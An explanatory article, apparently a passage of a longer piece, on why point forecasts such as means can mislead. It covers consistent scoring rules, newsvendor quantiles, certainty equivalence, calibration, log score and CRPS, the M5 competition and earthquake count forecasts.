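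The percentage measures distort the ranking even more. When the outcome is close to zero, dividing the miss by it makes the penalty enormous unless the forecast is tiny too. Mr. Bayes's best answer under absolute percentage error is therefore 0.0000000001, which is never wrong by more than about 100% unless the outcome is even smaller. Relative error divides the miss by the forecast instead, so it favors high forecasts. A forecast of 5 shrinks every miss to a fifth of its size, while a forecast of 0.05 makes it twenty times larger.

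Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses and organisations, from 1995, 2006 and 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. He warns that this measure favours forecasts that are far too low and advises businesses and organisations to reconsider using it.

His main remedy is to settle the target before anyone makes a forecast. Whoever asks for the forecast can name the scoring function, which lets the forecaster work out the best number, as Mr. Bayes did. Or they can ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean or the 0.9 quantile, and score it with a function that is consistent for that quantity. A scoring function is consistent for a quantity if forecasters always get the lowest expected penalty by reporting that quantity's value under their own predictive distribution.

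Squared error is consistent for the mean, but it is not the only such function. Take any smooth convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never curves downwards, and draw the straight line that touches the graph at the forecast *x*. The height of the graph above that line at the outcome *Y* is

$$\phi(Y)-\big[\phi(x)+(Y-x)\,\phi'(x)\big],$$

and Gneiting notes that a penalty equal to this gap is also consistent for the mean. Choosing $\phi(x)=x^2$ gives squared error. Apart from a constant multiplier, squared error is the only function of this kind that depends on the size of the miss alone.

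For some useful quantities, no scoring function makes the correct value the unique best forecast across a broad class of distributions. Gneiting proved this for conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in a stated share of the worst cases, which financial firms use to measure risk. A bank therefore cannot rank two forecasters of that number by average penalty the way it could if they were forecasting a mean or a quantile.

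Forecasters often publish a number without stating whether it is a mean, a median or some other summary of the distribution, and users often assume it is a mean. In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019) estimated which summary best matched the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and a European weather centre's forecasts of daily rain in London, allowing the summary to change with circumstances. They found that both sets of forecasts tended to exaggerate when extreme values looked likely, so a user who reads them as means will sometimes expect too much growth or rain.

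### How much to order when shortages and leftovers cost different amounts

In *The DNA of Supply Chains*, a chapter of his book *The Flaw of Averages*, Stanford University management scientist Sam Savage uses a firm that stocks a perishable drug to show what happens when a firm plans for average demand. Demand averages five cases a month, so the firm stocks five. It loses $50 on each case that expires and pays extra for air freight on each case it is short. If demand is exactly five, it has neither expense. In O'Reilly's online edition of the book, Savage recalls that when he tells classes, falsely, that the average cost is therefore zero, nearly all his students nod.

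The cost is zero only when demand exactly matches the stock. If the firm loses $c_o$ on each surplus case and $c_s$ on each missing one, its total cost is $c_s+c_o$ times the pinball loss with

$$\alpha=\frac{c_s}{c_s+c_o}.$$

The best order is therefore the α quantile of demand, or the smallest whole number of cases that covers demand with probability at least α. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

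Suppose demand averages two cases a month and follows either of the two distributions for the cell. Each expired case still costs $50. If each missing case costs $200, the target is 200/250, or 80%. If each missing case costs $950, perhaps because a patient goes without treatment, the target is 95%.

| Target | Demand (mean 2) | Best order | Expected cost of best order | Expected cost of ordering 2 |
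|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Poisson | 3 | $105 | $135 |
| 80% | Negative binomial, *k* = 0.1 | 1 | $384 | $386 |
| 95% | Poisson | 5 | $172 | $541 |
| 95% | Negative binomial, *k* = 0.1 | 12 | $1,142 | $1,545 |

Whether a wider spread of demand requires more stock depends on the target. At the 80% target, the firm should order less under the negative binomial distribution than under the Poisson, because under the negative binomial most months have no demand. At the 95% target, it should order more than twice as much as under the Poisson, to cover the occasional very busy month.

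But ordering the wrong amount doesn't always cost much. With the negative binomial distribution and the 80% target, ordering the average costs only $2 a month more than ordering the best amount. The difference is larger at the 95% target, where ordering the average costs three times as much as the best order under the Poisson distribution and about a third more under the negative binomial. Even the best order is expensive when demand varies widely, because no single quantity suits both the empty months and the busy ones.

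Gneiting's lecture slides *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* describe a wind farm that has to predict its output. If it produces more than it predicted, it sells the surplus at a loss, and if it produces less, it buys the difference on the spot market. The costs per unit of predicting too little and too much determine which quantile it should predict, and that quantile is the median only if the two costs are equal.

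### When the average is enough

The average has a strong case when costs rise in a straight line. If a decision costs a fixed amount *a* plus *b* for each event, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a+bN]=a+b\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

An insurer that pays $1,000 for each event in the cell should expect to pay $2,000 a year whether *k* is 0.1 or infinite. If a health agency is choosing between two equally expensive vaccines and wants to prevent as many cases as possible, it needs only the mean number of cases each would prevent. The rest of the distribution affects how much the result will vary, but not which vaccine better meets that goal.

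Averages also work well for totals over many independent cases, because the highs and lows largely cancel. Over *n* independent negative binomial cells, the total has a mean of 2*n* and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{42n}$. The standard deviation is 32% of the mean for 100 cells and 3.2% for 10,000, compared with 7% and 0.7% for Poisson cells with the same mean. A national agency with 10,000 negative binomial cells can plan for 20,000 events with some confidence if it can move crews freely between them, but a local office covering one cell still cannot plan around its average of two.

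This cancelling depends heavily on the counts being independent. If the counts in any two of those 10,000 cells have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 3.2% of the mean to 33%, and adding more cells barely reduces it. A shared cause such as a wet winter or a new virus could easily produce a correlation that small. Very heavy tails also slow the cancelling, as in the multiplicative game, where the average becomes stable only over billions of players.

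One argument for the average comes from economics. In 1956 Herbert Simon showed that, for a certain class of planning problems, a decision maker can replace uncertain future quantities with their means and still choose the best action. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, proved a version for plans that run over several periods. The planner's best action in the first period is the same as if every uncertain quantity were certain to equal its mean. In later periods the planner can take account of what has happened since.

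A building engineer's problem shows how it works. The engineer chooses an amount of heating *u* to bring a building close to a target temperature *t*. Each unit of heating adds *a* degrees. Without heating, the temperature would be ε, which depends on the weather and has mean $\bar\varepsilon$. If discomfort rises with the square of the miss, and the cost of heating is $ru^2$, the expected total cost is

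$$\mathbb{E}\big[(au+\varepsilon-t)^2\big]+ru^2=(au+\bar\varepsilon-t)^2+ru^2+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The variance of ε increases the loss, but the engineer's choice of heating *u* cannot change that variance. The best choice is $u=a(t-\bar\varepsilon)/(a^2+r)$, which depends on the weather only through the mean $\bar\varepsilon$. So an engineer with the whole predictive distribution would choose the same heating as one who knew only the average.

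Clouse (2018), in *Short Takes on Monetary Policy Strategy*, applies the same reasoning to a central bank that sets an interest rate before it knows what shocks will hit the economy. The bank wants to keep inflation and unemployment close to their targets, and its loss is the sum of the squared misses. Its best interest rate depends only on the expected shocks. Their variance, skew and fat tails make the bank worse off but do not change the best rate. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically in a problem with many periods, where raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3 increased the expected loss but left the best decision rule unchanged.

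The result depends on three conditions. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* requires the first two, a quadratic measure of success and linear constraints. Under a quadratic measure, missing by ten is a hundred times as bad as missing by one, and too high is as bad as too low. Linearity means that each unit of action has the same effect as the one before it. The third condition is that the action does not change the amount of uncertainty.

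The engineer's problem no longer meets the last condition if the heater's strength is uncertain. Suppose *a* has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, independently of the weather, and ignore the cost of heating. More heating then makes the temperature more uncertain, which adds $0.25u^2$ to the expected cost. The best amount of heating falls to 80% of the amount calculated from the averages alone. Clouse describes the same effect for a central bank that is unsure how strongly the economy responds to interest rates, and credits the idea to William Brainard's 1967 work. In many cases such a bank should respond more cautiously than it would if it used only the averages, though in some it should respond more strongly.

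A planner who distrusts the whole model can still separate forecasting from planning. Hansen and Sargent showed this in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* for a planner who wants a rule that works even if the model is somewhat wrong. The planning step stays the same, and only the forecasts that go into it change.

Few real costs are exactly quadratic, but the theorem is still useful because a smooth cost that is lowest when the forecast is exactly right is usually close to quadratic for small misses. If outcomes stay near the mean, planning for the mean will therefore be close to the best plan. The approximation gets worse as the spread grows, so the same planning method can work well for Poisson counts and badly for widely scattered ones.

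*Certainty equivalence* (2024) shows that when the loss is the distance between the action and the outcome, acting on the average gives at most three times the expected loss of the best action, however heavy the tail. It credits the result to Hans Witsenhausen's 1969 work. For the negative binomial cell, forecasting 2 instead of 0 gives about one and a half times the expected loss. The limit does not apply when missing low and missing high have different losses. In the stocking problem with Poisson demand and a 95% target, ordering the average gives slightly more than three times the minimum expected loss.

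### Where the average gives the wrong answer

*The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) points out that replacing a random quantity by its mean is not a well-defined instruction. The same system can have two equivalent descriptions, one in terms of a quantity and one in terms of its square root, and the two can give different answers. Suppose a square field has sides of either 1 or 3 kilometres, with equal probability. The average side is 2 kilometres, which gives an area of 4 square kilometres, but the possible areas are 1 and 9 square kilometres, which average 5.

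Jensen's inequality is the general rule behind this. If *f* is a convex function, like the square, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(Y)]\ge f\big(\mathbb{E}[Y]\big),$$

and for a concave function, one whose graph never curves upwards, the inequality runs the other way. Savage (2026), in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, blames neglect of this rule for projects that run late, go over budget and earn less than planned. Not every overrun has that cause, but the rule does explain why a plan can disappoint on average when every forecast in it is a correct mean.

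*The Flaw of Averages*, a newspaper article by Savage (2000), describes a company planning a microchip factory. Annual demand will be between 50,000 and 150,000 chips, with an average of 100,000. The company builds a factory that can make 100,000 chips, calculates a profit of $10 million at that level of sales, and tells its board to expect $10 million on average. But average profit will be lower, because the company earns less when demand is below 100,000 and the factory can't make more chips when demand is above it.

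Savage does not calculate the true average profit, but we can if we assume that every level of demand in the range is equally likely and that the company earns $100 on each chip it sells. Half the time it sells 100,000 chips, and the other half it sells 75,000 on average. Its average sales are therefore 87,500 chips, and its average profit is $8.75 million. If demand could be anywhere from 0 to 200,000, the forecast would still be 100,000, but the average profit would fall to $7.5 million.

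This kind of calculation works better for quantiles than for means, because an increasing function turns a quantile of its input into the same quantile of its output. Profit never falls as demand rises, so the median profit is the profit at median demand, which is $10 million. The same holds for any quantile, as Gneiting notes, which makes quantiles convenient for a wind farm whose output depends on the cube of the wind speed. Means are more convenient for totals, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

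Thresholds are an extreme case, because the consequences change sharply at one point. O'Reilly's edition of Savage's book describes a bank that pays a $1,000 bonus to each employee who sells at least 201 accounts, when average sales are 200. An employee with average sales gets no bonus, so a budget based on average sales would set aside nothing for bonuses. If about half the staff sell more than 200, the bank will pay about $500 per employee on average. River dikes also have a threshold, because a flood slightly above the top can do far more damage than one slightly below it.

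The two distributions for the cell differ most at high thresholds. Suppose ten or more events in a year would overwhelm the local hospital and cause a loss of $1 million, while fewer would cause no loss. The expected loss is about $46 a year if the counts are Poisson and about $63,000 if they are negative binomial with *k* = 0.1.

Certainty equivalence also fails when missing in one direction is worse than missing by the same amount in the other. Clouse considers a central bank that dislikes inflation above its target more than inflation below it. The more uncertain inflation becomes, the higher the bank should set interest rates, even if its average forecast has not changed. For the same reason, the drug firm should order more than its average demand forecast when shortages are very expensive.

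Relying on the average is most dangerous when a bad enough result ends the process. Savage's article describes a retiree who has $200,000 in an American share index and wants it to last 20 years. The index has returned about 14% a year on average, and Savage suggests that a steady 14% would support withdrawals of $32,000 a year. That amount is slightly too high, since the money would last just under 16 years with withdrawals at the end of each year. Savage then tested the plan using actual returns from different starting years. The fund lasted the full 20 years if it started in 1974, but it ran out after 8 years if it started in 1973, 13 years if it started in 1975 and 10 years if it started in 1976. The average return was between 14% and 15.4% in all four cases.

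The order of good and bad years affects how much money the retiree has left. If the fund gains 50% in its first year and loses 22% in its second, the average return is 14% and the retiree has about $177,000 left after two withdrawals. If the loss comes first, the average is the same but only $154,000 is left, because the withdrawal after the loss leaves less money in the fund to grow the next year. Once the fund reaches zero, later good years cannot help the retiree, although they still raise the average return.

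## How is a forecast distribution produced and scored?

The drug firm's best order and the retiree's risk of running out of money both depend on more than the average, so forecasters have to estimate the whole distribution from past data. They have several methods, each of which relies on a different assumption. A forecast distribution is harder to judge than a point forecast because it is a full set of probabilities, while the outcome is only one number.

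### Fitting a distribution to data

One method is to choose a family of distributions and let its parameters depend on the inputs. Suppose a shop wants to forecast tomorrow's sales of a product from inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, such as the day of the week and last week's sales. With the negative binomial family, the model could be

$$\ln m=a_0+a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots,\qquad \ln k=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots$$

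The logarithms keep *m* and *k* positive. Software finds the coefficients that make the past sales most probable. Tomorrow's inputs then give an *m* and a *k*, which together determine the probability of every possible number of sales. Because *k* has its own equation, the relative spread can be small for an ordinary Tuesday and large for the day before a holiday.

Ziel (2021) points out in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that most machine learning software fits only one parameter, usually the mean. Training on squared error amounts to assuming a normal distribution with the same variance everywhere, and training on a Poisson penalty ties the variance to the mean. Fitting the spread separately is harder because spread is measured from the mean, so any error in the mean distorts it too. Ziel notes that good models therefore tend to use simpler equations for the spread than for the mean.

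This method assumes that the chosen family includes a distribution close to the true one. For the cell that has 23 events with probability 2/23 and otherwise none, a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance would put 24% of its probability on counts from 1 to 22. Those counts never happen, and more data would not fix the mismatch.

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, does not require choosing a family of distributions. The forecaster fits a separate equation for each quantile by minimising its pinball loss on past data. The method assumes that each equation has roughly the right form, such as a straight line, and that there is enough data near each quantile. The second assumption is hard to meet in the tails, since only one outcome in 200 exceeds the 0.995 quantile.

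Quantiles fitted separately can also be inconsistent. Suppose an ice cream shop's fitted median is $10+2t$ tubs a day, where *t* is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and its fitted 0.9 quantile is $30+t$. The lines cross at 20 degrees, so at 25 degrees the median is 60 tubs and the 0.9 quantile is 55, which is impossible because a 0.9 quantile can't be lower than the median. The forecaster can sort the two numbers into the right order, although this doesn't show which line was wrong, or can fit the lines with a constraint that keeps them from crossing.

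A neural network can instead divide the range of possible outcomes into many small bins and give each one a probability. TabPFN, a model for tables of data from the company Prior Labs, works this way. Its developers train it in advance on synthetic data, and users then apply it to their own tables. For each prediction, the network produces a number $z_j$ for every bin *j*, and the probability of that bin is

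$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

The model spreads the probability evenly within each bin. The bins are narrow where the synthetic outcomes were common and wide in the tails. Prior Labs sets the bin borders before training, and the software rescales them to the mean and standard deviation of the user's data.

Bins can represent skewed distributions or ones with two peaks, without a formula for the shape. In Prior Labs' two-peaked example, the mean falls in the empty gap between the peaks. Yet according to *Regression should predict full distributions*, TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, return only the mean by default. The method assumes that what the network learned from synthetic data carries over to the user's problem. Prior Labs advises caution when inputs are well outside the training range, because the model gives no warning.

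Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build an interval around its point forecast. Suppose a forecaster has 99 past cases that were not used to fit the model. To get a 90% prediction interval, the forecaster sorts the 99 absolute errors, takes the 90th smallest, and adds and subtracts it from the new forecast. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The outcome falls inside the interval when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance of happening however poor the model is.

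The guarantee fails if conditions change, for example when a new virus variant starts to spread. It also holds only on average across all cases. If half of a forecaster's cells are calm and half are volatile, a 90% interval could contain every outcome in the calm cells and only 80% in the volatile ones. This basic version gives every case an interval of the same width and doesn't describe how probability is distributed within that interval.

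### Calibration and sharpness

Whatever the method, the stated probabilities should match how often the outcomes occur. A set of forecasts is calibrated if about 10% of outcomes are at or below the 0.1 quantile, half are at or below the median, and so on. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show why forecasters need both calibration and sharpness. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean μ that varied from case to case. The "perfect" forecaster knew μ in each case and gave the correct distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.82. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes and always gave a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both were calibrated, but the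 perfect forecaster's distributions were sharper because that forecaster had more information.

To check calibration, a forecaster can calculate *F*(*y*), the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome *y*, for each forecast. This is called the probability integral transform. If an outcome falls at the forecast's 0.3 quantile, for example, the result is 0.3. Over many calibrated forecasts, the results spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them is roughly flat.

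According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a U shape means that too many outcomes land in the tails, so the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope usually means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

Counts need a small adjustment because many outcomes are tied, but the same faults show up. If a forecaster uses the Poisson distribution for cells that are really negative binomial with *k* = 0.1, too many outcomes fall at both ends of the forecast. The Poisson forecast gives zero events a probability of 14%, but zero happens 74% of the time. It gives six or more events a probability of 1.7%, but they happen 10% of the time.

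A histogram can still be flat when forecasts are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. Suppose a retailer predicts daily sales spread evenly between 0 and 10 at a small shop and between 100 and 110 at a large one. Actual sales are spread evenly between 0 and 5 at the small shop and between 105 and 110 at the large one. The small shop's results fill the lower half of the histogram and the large shop's fill the upper half, so the combined histogram is flat although both forecasts are wrong. Checking each shop separately would show the errors.

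### Scoring a whole distribution

To rank forecasters, we need a single number that rewards both calibration and sharpness. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is minus the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% and reports *p* expects a penalty of

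$$-\big[0.6p+0.4(1-p)\big]=-0.4-0.2p,$$

which is lowest at *p* = 1. The rule therefore rewards the forecaster for claiming that rain is certain.

Taking the logarithm fixes this. The log score is $-\ln f(y)$, where *f*(*y*) is the forecast probability of the outcome *y*, or the probability density if outcomes are continuous. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities are *g*(*n*) but reports *f*(*n*). Because $\ln x\le x-1$ for every positive *x*, the expected cost of reporting *f* instead of *g* is

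$$-\sum_n g(n)\ln\frac{f(n)}{g(n)}\;\ge\;-\sum_n g(n)\left(\frac{f(n)}{g(n)}-1\right)=\sum_n g(n)-\sum_n f(n)\;\ge\;0.$$

The sums cover every *n* the forecaster considers possible, so the *g*(*n*) add up to 1 and the *f*(*n*) add up to at most 1. The two sides of $\ln x\le x-1$ are equal only at *x* = 1, so any report other than *g* has a higher expected penalty.

The log score uses only the probability of the exact outcome. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, also takes account of how far away the rest of the distribution was:

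$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome *y* is at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. At each threshold *z*, the score compares the forecast probability of an outcome at or below *z* with whether that happened.

CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. To see why, let $q_\alpha$ be the forecast's α quantile. If $q_\alpha$ is below *y*, its pinball loss is α for each unit of distance between them. A point *z* below *y* lies in that gap for every α up to *F*(*z*), so over all the quantiles it contributes

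$$\int_0^{F(z)}\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12F(z)^2.$$

In the same way, a point *z* above *y* contributes $\tfrac12(1-F(z))^2$. Adding up the contributions of every *z* gives half the CRPS, so

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1L_\alpha(q_\alpha,y)\,d\alpha.$$

A point forecast puts all the probability on one value, $x$. The squared difference in the definition of CRPS is then 1 between $x$ and the outcome $y$ and 0 everywhere else, so the score is the absolute error, $|x-y|$. Forecasters can therefore compare point forecasts and distributions on the same scale, in the units of the outcome.

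The two distributions with mean 2 show how differently the scores behave. Lower is better for both.

| | Log score, Poisson | Log score, negative binomial (*k* = 0.1) | CRPS, Poisson | CRPS, negative binomial (*k* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of 0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Outcome of 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Outcome of 20 | 30.5 | 6.2 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Average if counts are Poisson | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
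| Average if counts are negative binomial | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The correct distribution does better on average under both scores, but the wrong one can score better on a single outcome. If the counts are negative binomial, the Poisson forecast has the better log score whenever there are between one and six events, which happens 18% of the time. If the counts are Poisson, the negative binomial forecast scores better 14% of the time, mostly when there are no events.

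A short test can also miss the outcomes that most affect the score. When counts follow a negative binomial distribution, about two thirds of the negative binomial forecast's advantage in log score comes from the 9% of cells with seven or more events. A test of ten independent cells has a 40% chance of including no such cells.

The log score and CRPS differ most when the outcome is 20 events. The Poisson distribution gives that outcome a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion, and the negative binomial gives it about 1 in 500. The log score penalises the Poisson forecast heavily for this, but the two forecasts get similar CRPS values because both put most of their probability far below 20. More than 90% of the average gap in CRPS comes from the thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 events, so a hospital mainly worried about ten or more events would learn little about that risk from the ordinary CRPS.

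The log score can, however, be too sensitive. If a forecast gives zero probability to something that happens, its score is infinite, and so is the average score, however good the other forecasts were. Bosse and colleagues add that the log score is hard to calculate from simulated outcomes, because the forecaster must first turn the simulations into a smooth density.

Under any proper score, the true distribution scores best on average, but two proper scores can rank a pair of wrong distributions differently. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares normal forecasts with the correct mean but double or half the true variance. The forecast that is too wide gets the better expected log score, and the one that is too narrow gets the better expected CRPS. When the true variance is 1, forecasting a variance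 of 2 worsens the expected log score by 0.10, and forecasting 0.5 worsens it by 0.15. The expected CRPS worsens by 0.020 and 0.014, respectively.

Buchweitz and colleagues proved that CRPS favours overly narrow forecasts in this way for any shape of distribution, as long as the forecast has the correct shape and only its scale is wrong. The log score usually favours overly wide forecasts, though not for every family of distributions. The choice of score can change real rankings. When they scored COVID-19 death forecasts both ways, the same combined forecast came first each time, but one team rose from sixth under the log score to second under CRPS, and another fell from fourth to eighth.

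### Why judging only the extreme events misleads

Public discussion of forecasts often focuses on extreme events, and Lerch and colleagues show why this is a bad way to judge forecasters. One of their examples of this focus is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

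The simulation also included an "extremist", who knew as much as the perfect forecaster but shifted every forecast up by 2.5. All three forecasters were scored on every outcome, then only on outcomes above 1.64, which are the highest 5%.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
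| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a disaster can do well by always predicting one, because nobody counts the false alarms.

A proper scoring rule stops being proper when evaluators select cases by their outcomes, and the negative binomial cell shows how much a forecaster can then gain by misreporting. If evaluators look only at cells with ten or more events, a forecaster can improve every log score by 2.8 by moving all the probability onto those counts and keeping their relative chances the same. The false forecasts for the other 94% of cells don't hurt the forecaster's score because evaluators never look at those cells.

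Even when forecasters are honest, checking their forecasts only against unusually high outcomes makes good forecasts seem too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its forecast was at fault. On most days when the shop sells out, demand was above the forecast average, so even a calibrated forecaster would appear to underestimate it. The shop can avoid this bias by examining days when its forecast was high, because it made the forecast before any customers arrived.

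Evaluators who care about extremes can emphasise them without discarding ordinary cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference at each threshold *z* by a weight, which might be 1 above 1.64 and 0 below. Every outcome still counts, so a forecaster who often gives high values too much probability is penalised when those values do not occur. With that weight, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

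However, when Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably each score identified the correct distribution, the ordinary log score often did as well as the weighted scores or better. A forecaster with a limited record may do better to use all of it.

### What happened in a large retail competition

The M5 Uncertainty competition tested many of these methods on sales at the American retailer Walmart. Entrants had to predict nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The quantiles were the median and the ends of four prediction intervals: 0.25 and 0.75 for the 50% interval, 0.165 and 0.835 for 67%, 0.025 and 0.975 for 95%, and 0.005 and 0.995 for 99%.

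The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores over more than five years, and entrants forecast the next 28 days. Most of the series (30,490) each recorded sales of one product in one store. The others were totals by product, department, store or state, up to a total for the whole data set. The organisers scored entries by pinball loss, adjusted for the scale of each series and weighted by its recent sales in dollars.

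The University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page lists David Lander and Russ Wolfinger as the winners. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) reports that they scored 0.154, ahead of 0.159 for second place. The entry it describes came sixth of 909 with 0.162.

*Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that the top-ranked entries mostly used gradient-boosted trees, a technique that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The third-placed entry combined such trees with neural networks, according to *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023). The second-placed entry predicted the median separately from the other quantiles. So did the 13th-placed entry, which Chiew and Choong (2022) describe in *A solution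 for M5 Forecasting*.

The strongest of the organisers' benchmarks was ARIMA, a classical method that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. The entry from de Rezende and colleagues had a 49% lower loss than ARIMA for total sales across all stores. Ziel puts the best entries' advantage at around 12% for single products in single stores. ARIMA's overall score was about 0.205, calculated from the margins that de Rezende and colleagues list, so the winners' loss was about a quarter lower.

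The sixth-placed entry had the lowest loss of any entry for single products in single stores, and it used no machine learning. It modelled each day's sales with a negative binomial distribution, whose mean was based on recent sales and adjusted for the weekday, the month and events such as Easter. It then simulated 10,000 possible sequences of daily sales and calculated the quantiles from them. About 73% of the sales series at this level were intermittent, with many days of no sales, which probably helped a method designed for counts.

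Choosing a distribution suited to counts is not enough to produce a good forecast. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objected that the benchmarks assumed normal errors and could therefore predict negative or fractional sales. He tried simple alternatives that ignored recent trends. For single products in single stores, a Poisson distribution fitted to each series' whole history had a loss of 0.360. Quantiles of past sales on the same weekday did better, at 0.310, but ARIMA appeared to beat both, perhaps because it followed changes over time. The best entry scored 0.264.

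The Poisson distribution did much worse on totals. If a chain sells 30,000 items a day on average, a Poisson forecast has a standard deviation of only 173, or 0.6% of the mean. Weekends and holidays affect sales of many products at once, so real totals vary far more.

In Ziel's tests on single products, letting the mean depend on recent sales, the weekday, the item and the store nearly removed the gap in pinball loss between the Poisson and the negative binomial. The average loss was 0.2112 for the Poisson and 0.2105 for the negative binomial, compared with 0.2299 for ARIMA. The negative binomial had a clearer lead, 2.10 against 2.27, on a measure based on the log score with a penalty for complexity. As with the cell, two distributions can be almost equal on a score built from pinball losses and still differ clearly on the log score.

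A lower loss might not change what a shop does, either. Kolassa looked at 929 products at a European retailer and found that the shop could order only 18% of them one at a time. The most common pack size was 12. If a shop has nothing in stock and must order in packs of 12, it will place the same order whether its forecast is 4 or 6.

Newer forecasting models also need this kind of test. *Regression should predict full distributions* criticizes popular benchmarks for tabular models, such as TabArena, for focusing on point estimates. For time series, the 2026 benchmark *Beyond Accuracy* measures whether five foundation models (models trained in advance on many series) and two other methods are over- or underconfident. It also compares prediction heads, the final parts of a network that turn its internal numbers into a distribution.

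*Beyond Accuracy* also examines long forecasts that a model builds step by step, using its own earlier predictions as inputs. Such forecasts can easily understate the spread. Suppose a quantity changes each day by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 25 days its standard deviation is 5, but a model that passes only its average prediction from one day to the next would give a standard deviation of 1.

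## What is lost when an earthquake forecast gives one expected number per cell?

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international project that tests forecasts against later earthquakes. For years, it divided each test region into cells of space, time and magnitude, and asked every competing team for only the expected number of earthquakes in each cell. A team whose model produced a whole distribution had to discard everything except the mean.

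CSEP then scored the forecasts as if every count followed a Poisson distribution and the cells were independent. If $x_i$ is the expected count in cell *i* and $y_i$ is the number of earthquakes that occurred there, the score is

$$LL=\sum_i\big(y_i\ln x_i-x_i-\ln y_i!\big).$$

This is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Savran, Werner and colleagues write in *Pseudo-prospective Evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS Forecasts During the 2019 Ridgecrest Sequence* that the format had a practical advantage, because any model that could produce an expected count could enter, even if nobody could write down a formula for the probabilities it implied.

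But earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so real counts are neither Poisson nor independent. Seismologists have often dealt with this by declustering, or removing aftershocks from the record before analysing it. Kagan (2009), in *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers*, objects that the several methods for doing this are mostly based on ad hoc rules and give different results.

### Why aftershocks give counts a heavy tail

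The standard model of aftershocks is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Background earthquakes arrive independently, and every earthquake, including an aftershock, can trigger more. In the version that Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues (2019) used in *Forecasting the Full Distribution of Earthquake Numbers Is Fair, Robust and Better*, the rate of earthquakes at place *r* and time *t* is

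$$\lambda(r,t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\frac{K\,e^{a(m_i-M_0)}\;e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}}{(t-t_i+c)^{1+\omega}\,\big(\lVert r-r_i\rVert^2+d\,e^{\gamma(m_i-M_0)}\big)^{1+\rho}}.$$

The background rate is μ. The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with magnitude $m_i$, time $t_i$ and place $r_i$, and $M_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the model. The term $Ke^{a(m_i-M_0)}$ is the productivity, which makes large earthquakes trigger more aftershocks than small ones. The two factors in the denominator make the triggering fade with time and distance. With the values Nandan and colleagues chose for their simulations, an earthquake triggers aftershocks about 160 times more slowly after 100 days than after one day. The term $e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}$ ends the effect after some decades.

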